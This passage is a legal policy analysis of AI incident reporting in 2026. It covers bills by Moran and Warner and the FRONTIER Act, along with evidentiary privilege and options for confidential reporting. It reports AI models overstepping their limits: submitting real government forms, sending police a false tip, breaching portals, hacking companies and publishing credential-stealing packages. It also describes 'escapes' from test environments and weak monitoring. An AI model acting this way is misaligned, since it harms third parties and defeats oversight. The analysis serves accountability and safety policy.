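The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were less dramatic. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic told the department on October 8 and published a report the next day. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action.

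In another incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company notified the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

Neither a promise of legal protection nor a reporting deadline could have led the company to report the tip in August. The deadlines in California, New York and the EU all start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. A duty to report also needs a duty to look for incidents, but in the United States the October practices on monitoring are voluntary.

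Even if the event had been discovered immediately, it would probably not have triggered the state laws. The model deceived the police, not its developer, and the false tip caused none of the injuries in the definition. The event does seem to fit the federal definition of a control incident, assuming nobody had instructed the model to contact a real police force. The December memorandum would be little help with such a report, because a false message sent through a public form is hard to describe as a cybersecurity incident.

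Detection was also poor at other companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because there is so much data. The researchers' estimate of undetected escapes is a guess, but it is more believable because Anthropic took months to find the false tip.

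### Delays after a company knew

Fischer and Presta describe two other cases, in which companies were slow to disclose incidents they already knew about. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

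OpenAI later apologized to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish an internal investigation. Fear of liability could cause the same delay, because lawyers generally prefer to know all the facts before a client admits anything. A company also has little reason to say publicly that it feared being sued, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't show whether legal exposure was a cause. A short first notice, like the one in the EU's code, would address the reason OpenAI gave.

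The stronger evidence about legal exposure may be what happened after companies disclosed information. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Anthropic's disclosure in October then led to complaints from the Philadelphia police and a public warning from the White House, and OpenAI's report to the AI Office led to an investigation. Much of that scrutiny was deserved. But a developer that finds a similar incident in its own logs, and has no reason to think anyone else noticed it, now has a fairly good idea of the likely consequences of reporting it.

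## US bills that would protect AI incident reports

Two bills introduced in the summer of 2026 would protect AI incident reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on June 25. It would require developers to report dangerous events and capabilities to the Commerce Department, and would stop courts and regulators from using most of that information against the developers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the Senate on July 21. Its reporting system would be voluntary and would offer developers little besides secrecy.

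### What Moran's bill would require

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, based mainly on what the models can do. That deadline may be too short. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed the 2022 cyber incident law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

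A covered developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

- The model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access.
- Someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model itself tries to move them out without permission.
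- The model could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure, on a scale that poses serious risks.
- The model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety.
- The model could help people who otherwise lack the ability to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
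- One of these events or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck prevented it.
- Something else happens that Commerce has added to the list by regulation.

Moran's bill would clearly cover the water-plant finding and a finding that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It would make a dangerous capability reportable before any incident occurs, whereas the state laws and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after one.

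Behavior that a developer deliberately brings out in a test does not count, as long as the model is not in production use and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI could hardly have relied on this exclusion for the Hugging Face breach, because it had not designed its test to produce an attack on a real company. It would very probably have had to report the breach within a week.

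The near-miss category covers events prevented by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's actions, a user's lack of skill or "other fortuity". Suppose a user gets workable instructions for growing a pathogen but cannot follow them. The developer would have to report this, but not a case in which its filter blocked the answer. Commerce does not need a report on every blocked request, but this limit also leaves out cases in which several safeguards failed and the last one held. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports could show which safeguards catch which failures, but this category would include only cases in which none did. A company that reports a near miss also has to admit that its safeguards had nothing to do with the outcome, and few companies would want a plaintiff to read that.

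Reports must give the date the developer discovered the problem and what it knows about the cause, including any safeguard that failed. Commerce must require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The developer can file before it has all the facts and add the rest later.

The Commerce Department could subpoena records, question witnesses under oath and fine a developer up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million.

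The department would also have to notify ten members of Congress: the top leader of each party in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. It would have 48 hours if a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for other reports. But a cross-reference in the text seems to apply the 30-day limit only to supplemental reports, which looks like a drafting mistake. As a result, Congress might never hear about a less urgent matter if the developer filed only one report on it.

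### The protections in Moran's bill

The bill would exempt developers' submissions from FOIA, and it cites Exemption 3, as withholding laws passed since 2009 must. It would also bar disclosure under "any State or local law that requires disclosure of information or records". The drafters presumably meant public records laws, but a developer could argue that this wording excuses it from reporting the same incident to California under SB 53. A court would probably disagree, because nothing else in the bill suggests that it replaces state reporting duties.

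Submitting a report would not waive trade secret protection, attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' work on a case. Otherwise, a plaintiff could argue that a company waived the privilege for its lawyers' advice by showing that advice to the government.

The report also could not be used as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer, and opponents could not obtain it in discovery. The same would apply to anything the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. This wording follows the 2022 cyber incident law and, like that law, does not protect ordinary system logs.

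The clause protects the developer, not its staff. It would not clearly keep the report out of a case if prosecutors charged an individual engineer, or if a hospital sued another company that had deployed the model. The engineer who writes the report may therefore have a personal reason to be guarded. Aviation's Action Program avoids this problem by protecting the employee directly.

Finally, Moran's bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. PCII and the aviation programs make exceptions for crimes, and most of the aviation programs also exclude reckless or intentional violations. Moran's bill has no such exceptions. If a developer reported that it had knowingly ignored a danger, prosecutors could not show that admission to a jury.

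The ban on enforcement use covers information "submitted under this section", and the section includes Commerce's subpoena power. A developer that reported nothing until it was subpoenaed could argue that the records it then produced have the same protection as a prompt report. The 2022 law avoids this by letting regulators and prosecutors use subpoenaed information.

The rules against leaks are less developed. Commerce would have to write procedures to prevent unauthorized disclosure, and any agency that received a report from Commerce would have to follow the bill's restrictions. But those restrictions do not apply to the ten members of Congress, and the bill sets no specific penalty for an official who leaks a report.

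### The exceptions

Agencies could still use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. For example, officials could warn the water utilities and give details of the flaws to the people repairing the pumps. This exception overrides the ban on using reports to regulate. If another law let an agency delay a model's release, the agency could probably rely on the report to do so. The agency might even argue that fining the developer would prevent future risks by deterring other companies. Courts would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would leave little of the ban, but a cautious lawyer would still warn the company about it.

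Commerce could also use a report to enforce the reporting duty. Each report must include the discovery date, so a company that reports late provides proof that it missed the deadline. That gives the company some reason to stay silent, although the penalty could grow each day it fails to report.

The remaining exception preserves liability for the underlying event where someone can prove it with information "obtained independently of the report".

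### Could a developer make its own account unusable?

Suppose a developer turns off monitoring for a group of AI agents to save money, and two weeks later one of the agents breaks into a hospital's network. The developer files a frank report explaining who made the decision and why. The hospital sues, and California's attorney general opens a case because the developer had promised the monitoring in its published safety framework. Neither the hospital nor the attorney general can use the report in their cases, even though the law required the developer to file it anyway.

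The independent-evidence clause is a good reply in a case like this one. Emails and system settings recorded the decision before anyone wrote the report, and sending copies to Commerce would not protect the originals. The hospital's lawyers could request those originals and question the engineers under oath. They would lose the company's summary but could still prove the facts in it.

The reply is weaker when nobody outside the company knows what to look for. The hospital has its own network logs, but it may not be able to tell from them whose model was responsible. The report identifies the developer but is secret, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the victim. A near miss or a capability finding may have no victim, and the developer holds the test results, the logs and the model. An employee could come forward, but the bill does not protect employees who do.

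A developer could also limit the independent evidence of an incident. The bill does not require companies to keep logs, and lawyers could tell engineers to put their only candid analysis into drafts of the report, so that it exists solely for reporting. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but that is little help if nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

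It is also unclear what "independently" means when an investigator uses the report to work out which log file to request. Criminal law has a strict version of this rule. When the government compels a witness to testify under immunity, the Supreme Court's 1972 *Kastigar* decision requires prosecutors to show that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. The D.C. Circuit set aside Oliver North's convictions in 1990, partly because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his immunized testimony to Congress. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so courts could read Moran's clause more loosely. If they read it strictly, sharing reports with law enforcement, which the bill allows, could make later prosecutions harder.

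The objection is stronger against the limits on government than against the limits on private lawsuits. An injured hospital has a reason to sue and can get evidence through discovery. A regulator that learns about a near miss only from the developer may have no other way to prove what happened, even if the developer was reckless.

### Warner's voluntary system

Warner's bill would give NIST a year to set up a system through which companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected AI incidents. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so a near miss can qualify. A capability finding fits this definition less well, because a test result may reveal a risk without increasing it.

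NIST would also create a public database from these submissions and from public reports. It would choose which incidents to include, identify their causes and conceal the identity of "those affected" unless they agreed to be named. It is unclear whether this group includes the developer. Even if it does, readers could often guess the developer because so few companies build the most capable models. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident, but the developer could not block publication.

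The bill would exempt the information that companies submit from public disclosure under FOIA's Exemption 3 and under state, local and tribal records laws. Submitting it would not waive trade secret protection or any existing privilege, but the bill creates no new privilege for it. The incident-reporting provisions also do not limit enforcement. NIST does not regulate AI companies, but it could pass a report to an agency that does, and a plaintiff could ask for the developer's own copy.

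The drafters may have left out stronger protection on purpose, because another part of the same bill does have a liability shield. That part would set up a pilot program in which the NSA exchanges information about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the federal government. Nobody could sue a participating company for sharing information through the program. Like the shield in the 2015 cyber law, this one would not cover the events that the information describes.

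The bill would separately require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A developer that did not would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. The developer would not need the government's approval to release the model, nor would it have to fix any problems the NSA found, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains.

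The ban on disclosing voluntarily reported incidents does not cover information the NSA receives under this duty, so the developer would have to rely on existing secrecy laws. But the duty might encourage voluntary reporting, because a company gains less by hiding its model's ability to attack water plants if it expects the NSA to discover it.

| Exposure | Moran's compulsory reports | Warner's voluntary reports |
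|---|---|---|
| Public release | Exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws | Exempt from FOIA and state records laws, but NIST may publish an anonymized account |
| Regulatory enforcement | No use against the developer, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty | No restriction |
| Lawsuits | No use of the report or of material created solely for it | Existing privileges continue, but there is no new one |
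| Leaks to rivals or attackers | Commerce must write handling procedures | NIST must preserve the confidentiality of affected parties |

### The FRONTIER Act

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also keep some information secret. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, describes a confidential channel for these reports and a FOIA exemption for "assessment reports and supporting materials" that go to a new under secretary of commerce. If an incident report does not count as supporting material, the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 to keep it secret.

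The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, objects that the government could not use subpoenas to check what a developer reported. The essay contrasts this with aviation, which has both confidential reporting and accident investigators with subpoena power. Moran's bill would at least let Commerce ask further questions.

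### Prospects in 2027

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Moran's bill had gained two Democratic cosponsors by late August but had not received a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Warner's bill had no cosponsors that month and had not moved beyond its introduction, according to FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). Eleven other AI bills got further, clearing committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

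Democrats won both houses in November, so they will decide which bills advance in 2027. They may be more willing to support a reporting duty than to accept Moran's limits on evidence. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed draft legislation in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

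Bipartisan sponsorship may not be enough either. The FRONTIER Act came from a longer draft that also had sponsors from both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Developers may not insist on broad immunity. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, accepted liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", as Khan describes it. Moran could argue that the bill is consistent with this, because it limits what people can use as evidence without removing the developer's liability. Warner's disclosure bar would probably be easier to pass, since it takes no powers away from plaintiffs or regulators.

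## Which features suit AI hazard reports

Congress could borrow individual features from these laws, such as PCII's protection on receipt and aviation's conditional penalty relief. But AI development differs from the older industries in several ways, and some features that work for airlines would do little for AI developers.

### How AI differs from the older industries

The FAA's pooled system held data from 41 airlines, so a trend in it could have come from almost any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five companies that build the most capable AI models. A report about a model with an unusual skill might therefore reveal which company built it even after officials removed every name, especially if that company had just delayed a release. Its managers could probably also guess which employee wrote the report, since few people would have seen the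 test that showed the skill.

A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspended license, but no federal agency licenses AI developers, so they have no license to protect by reporting. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three arrangements that would give developers something similar to lose. A new institute in the Commerce Department could suspend a developer's operations, federal buyers could withdraw its authorization to sell to the government, or an industry body could revoke its security certificate. The institute would need an act of Congress, while the authorization for government sales could begin with guidance from the White House budget office.

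An airline can ground an aircraft with a cracked fuselage, but a hazard in one company's AI model may soon appear in other companies' models. O'Brien and colleagues note that less advanced models may later acquire capabilities that only the best models have today. Some of those models will have open weights, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

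Some AI findings are also instructions for misuse. A pilot's account of flying at the wrong altitude doesn't help anyone crash an airplane, but a full record of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen might help someone grow it. A government collection of every developer's worst findings would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts' views of how to report attacks on AI agents, lists leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself among the risks.

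Finally, there is no settled definition of an AI incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study nine American industries and describe how companies exploit vague or narrow rules. Carmakers told regulators that certain defects were unrelated to safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem the regulators had identified. Some states excused companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

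AI developers may be reading definitions narrowly too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes an incident in May 2026 in which OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly why.

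### Protection on receipt

This feature would let a developer tell the government about an urgent and unfamiliar finding without first persuading an official that it qualifies for protection. The definition would have to cover more than cyberattacks, and the developer would need to know what happens if the office rejects its report. PCII staff return or destroy rejected reports, which would be a poor rule for AI because officials who have read that a model can help make a pathogen should keep a record of it. An AI law could keep a rejected report confidential without limiting how officials use it.

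The protection would fail if companies used it to shield embarrassing files that have little to do with a hazard. The best way to prevent this is to protect only the copy that the government receives and leave the company's original records open to regulators and courts.

### Designation by program

With designation, an agency announces in advance which types of report it will protect. Developers would then be more certain whether their reports of regular hazards, such as jailbreaks or agents that nearly escape a test, are protected. Designation would be too slow for new hazards. The FAA, for example, has apparently not finished an order it proposed in 2025.

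A law could use both features, with designation for known types of hazard and temporary protection on receipt for anything else. LawAI recommends similar flexibility for California's reporting duty by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services add reportable incidents by regulation, because models' abilities change in ways that are hard to predict.

### Penalty relief that depends on a repair

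Relief from penalties addresses companies' fear of enforcement, and requiring a repair in exchange benefits the public. This relief works only if the company has broken a rule, a regulator can punish it, and someone can check the repair. The main penalties for AI developers now come from states and the EU, and a federal agency cannot waive them. A new federal reporting duty with fines, like the one in Moran's bill, would at least create penalties that a federal agency could waive.

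It is also harder to tell whether an AI company has repaired a problem than whether an airline has replaced a cracked panel. Wei and Heim observe that companies can patch many security flaws, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and hard to correct in the model itself. A developer might show that a new filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous answers in a test, but users may ask questions that the test left out. An agency should therefore require an outside evaluator to repeat the original test and try new variations.

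Making relief conditional on a fix would work best before release, when a developer can remove most of the danger by keeping the model off the market. It would work least well for models with open weights, because no later fix reaches every copy. The relief would also lose its value if officials accepted a company's word that it had fixed the problem, as they did with Southwest.

### A neutral recipient

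A developer may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish it. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad, and that neutral agencies are less prone to this. NASA's program for pilots is the usual example of success. But neutrality is not enough if companies see no benefit from taking part. A similar program for railroads, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

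Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. NASA doesn't need much authority, because the FAA can act on its warnings. A neutral AI office would need a partner that could tell a developer to restrict a model. The office would also have to keep reports away from officials who might use them to punish a company, such as by canceling its contracts. The White House's removal of the Commerce center's director over ties to Anthropic makes a promise to do this harder to believe.

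The Aviation Safety Action Program also relies on unions, which barely exist at AI companies. A law could give employees an independent representative, though the representative would lack a union's bargaining power.

### Pooled reports without names

If developers shared reports, they could find patterns in behavior that each might otherwise dismiss as a fluke, such as a model hiding its actions once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already runs a small exchange of this kind. Its six participants, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum reported in a May 2026 issue brief that the exchange had led to concrete improvements, but gave no examples or figures.

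Removing names offers little protection when there are so few contributors. It would be more realistic to assume that members can work out who reported something and to forbid them by contract to use the information against one another. Public summaries could combine several cases or be delayed until the source is less obvious.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers who contribute it. This discourages free riding, but it could keep a warning about a flaw from reaching a small open-weight developer whose model shares it. A better rule would be to share urgent warnings with anyone who can reduce the danger and reserve the fuller data for contributors.

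### Handling duties that bind the developer

The SGI rules control the company's own copy of the information, which PCII and the aviation bar do not. If a test record contains working instructions for a weapon, a leak from the developer is as harmful as a leak from the government. A similar AI rule could cover those instructions, attack methods that still work, and the details of how a company guards its model weights.

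The NRC's current ban on ordinary networked computers would not work for tests that run on thousands of connected chips. An AI rule would need something closer to the protected central system that the agency proposed in 2026.

The larger risk is that companies would mark too much information as protected. If the rule covered the existence of a danger as well as its technical details, an engineer could face prosecution for telling the public that managers had ignored the danger. The rule should not cover dates, decisions or general descriptions of what went wrong, and it should let employees take the full record to Congress or an inspector general.

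### Evidentiary privilege

Only a privilege would fully solve Comair's problem. Some evidence suggests that it would encourage candor. In a survey of health care providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were safe from legal discovery. But physicians' stated intentions are weak evidence of what an AI company's lawyers would do.

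As with Moran's bill, injured people would need other records to prove their case, and the developer decides how long to keep them. The EU requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual attack may go unnoticed for longer than that. LawAI wants California to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. A federal privilege should depend on a similar duty, so that a company loses the privilege if the underlying logs disappear. The privilege should also end where a judge finds evidence of a crime or recklessness.

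### An expiry date

Congress has good reason to revisit an AI reporting law after a few years, because the definitions are unsettled. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the law, but it would also bring the uncertainty that surrounds the 2015 cyber law. A safer design would require a review by a fixed date but leave the protections in force until Congress changed them.

### One dangerous finding over 200 days

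Suppose that on day 0 a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A biotechnology company already has early access to the model. One of the developer's engineers wants to end that access, but managers fear losing the contract and don't end it until day 12. On day 3 the developer reports the finding to the government, including transcripts of the test and a frank account of the managers' decision.

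On day 10, an employee of the biotechnology company follows the model's instructions and accidentally infects a colleague. On day 30, a journalist requests the developer's report, and on day 200, the infected colleague sues the developer.

The current PCII rules would probably not cover this finding. The table is based on each rule as it would stand if Congress adapted it to AI but changed nothing else.

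| | PCII-style rule | Aviation-style rule | SGI-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: finding | Puts no duty on the developer | Puts no duty on the developer | Developer must secure the dangerous details as soon as anyone records them |
| Day 3: report | Protection begins on arrival | Protection applies if the agency has designated such reports or agreed to accept this one | Agency must secure the details but can investigate the developer |
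| Day 30: records request | Agency refuses | Agency refuses if the report qualified | Agency withholds the details and needs Exemption 4 for the rest |
| Day 200: lawsuit | Worker cannot use the submission directly, and the parties fight over the developer's own copy | Court probably orders the developer to hand over its copy under a confidentiality order | Court can let approved lawyers and experts see the details, and the managers' decision has no special protection |

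Under the PCII-style rule, the office would have until day 33 to acknowledge the report, so the journalist's request might arrive before anyone had checked whether the report qualified for protection. The report would be presumed protected in the meantime. If the developer had attached its emails about the contract, it could argue, as the PCII rule suggests, that the worker may not use the company's copies of those emails either.

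The aviation-style rule carries more risk on day 3. Without an existing designation, the developer should first telephone, describe the finding in general terms and wait for a written decision. If it sent everything without waiting, its only protection would be Exemption 4. A separate waiver of penalties, on the FAA's terms, would not help if the managers' decision broke a rule, because they made it deliberately and the access stayed open for nine days after the report.

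The SGI-style rule divides the report most sensibly, because the worker's lawyers can prove what the managers knew and when without putting instructions for making a pathogen into a public court file. But the rule gives the developer no reason to write down the managers' decision, and the developer's lawyers might well have removed that part on day 3.

None of the three rules prevents the infection, although the government has a week's warning. Each would let the government give the biotechnology company some kind of warning, but the outcome depends on whether an official reads the report promptly, understands it and calls the company.

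### Proposals for confidential reporting

O'Brien and colleagues designed their system to address that problem. A government coordinator would receive findings about dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to "defenders", agencies that lead on particular risks. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. In the hypothetical, the coordinator would send the report to a biosecurity team on day 3.

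Kolt and colleagues propose that only the government would receive commercially sensitive details of how a developer trains its models, while other developers and independent experts would also receive information about risks and safeguards. The proposal combines liability safe harbors for taking part with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer that left the managers' decision out of its report could therefore be worse off than one that included it.

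*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, that would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, and they could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share an anonymous version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to its data. The paper proposes NIST because, like NASA in aviation, it does not enforce rules. However, the staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and lawyers would want a firmer promise than the proposal's general instruction to minimize retribution.

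The Hugging Face breach changed the emphasis of later proposals. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI allowed a limited investigation, which produced useful lessons but left important questions open. Kara recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigation of serious events, rules on preserving data, and follow-up checks that developers make repairs. Kara also calls for pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

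The investigations and the safe harbors depend on each other. A safe harbor gives a company's lawyers less reason to keep the first report short, but without investigators the government would reward the company for an account that nobody had checked. A pilot could also supply some of the evidence missing from other industries, if it recorded how many reports arrived, how detailed they were and whether investigators later found serious omissions.

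A similar combination has support in Europe. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and create independent investigators. LawAI suggests the milder step of having the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

Near misses are too useful for reporting to be left entirely to companies' discretion. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A system limited to serious harm would miss most of what there is to learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, because a broad duty to report could overwhelm officials with minor reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Requiring companies to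 report only the most alarming near misses, such as an agent defeating its developer's controls, would address much of the Forum's concern about volume.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a separate industry proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, Hugging Face and NVIDIA among its contributors. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. An event would count whether or not anyone intended it, which avoids arguments about a model's intent.

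In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported a mistake to NASA, objects that SAFE has no public body playing NASA's role and would admit governments only as observers. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public by default. SAFE could also offer less than NASA, because a private group cannot waive a fine or create a legal privilege.

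### The case for public reports and full liability

Other writers think the public should see more of this information, or that companies should remain fully liable for what it reveals. One reason to publish more is that outsiders are good at analyzing incidents. Arnold and Llerena, who also want confidentiality for trade secrets, observe that academics, skeptics and employees of rival companies quickly raised many of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach. They could do so only because the two companies had published accounts of it. If the companies had instead reported confidentially to one agency, its staff would have had to think of the same questions themselves.

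*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI incidents a separate item on Form 8-K, the public notice that listed companies file after important events, and reversing parts of a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. The proposal has become more relevant since Anthropic filed for a public stock offering in October 2026. It would still miss some hazards, because a frightening test result might matter greatly to public safety without much affecting the share price.

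Public reporting also puts pressure on companies to prevent incidents. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Those officials could punish the companies, and fear of enforcement may have made companies more careful. The decline is one of the few measured effects of any reporting rule. But data breaches have many victims who can complain, so the result may not apply to dangers that only a developer can see.

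The argument for full liability is strongest when an incident results from ordinary carelessness. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent escapes on faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If that is right, the developers look more like an airline that skipped inspections than a pilot who misheard an instruction. Thallam, who helped write the proposal for a national hub, still thinks Congress could set up incident reporting, and one can support that without supporting immunity.

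Liability may also have to fill gaps in regulation. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a federal center must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can release it if the center misses its deadline. The institute therefore treats liability for severe harm as the backstop. A safe harbor that weakened this liability would leave the public relying on a center that cannot stop a release.

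A reader commenting on Accascina's essay raises another objection to copying aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an airplane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it. The FAA can therefore check the pilot's account, while AI overseers mostly see what developers choose to show them.

The usual answer is that full liability discourages companies from looking for problems or writing them down. The AI Incident Database similarly argues that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. Wei and Heim note that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. Supporters of liability can reply that the law should require the records. LawAI, for example, recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Such a duty would help with automatic logs, but no law can easily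 compel an engineer to write a candid analysis.

Public reports of dangerous capabilities could also help attackers. An AI agency could reduce this risk by following the example of the NRC's public event reports and publishing the date, the developer and the general nature of an incident while withholding the technical details. If the finding concerns an unreleased model, a hostile government might learn what is now possible from even the general description, so delaying publication would sometimes be reasonable.

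Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, and suggested separate systems for each. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly recommends compulsory, voluntary and public reporting channels, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Serious harm could then lead to a public report and ordinary liability, while near misses and test results could go to a confidential channel.

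One event can call for both a confidential report and a public one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a confidential exchange can trigger a duty to report. But if a confidential report excused a company from the public one, companies with serious incidents would choose confidentiality. The duty to report publicly should therefore depend on what happened, whether or not the company has already reported it confidentially.
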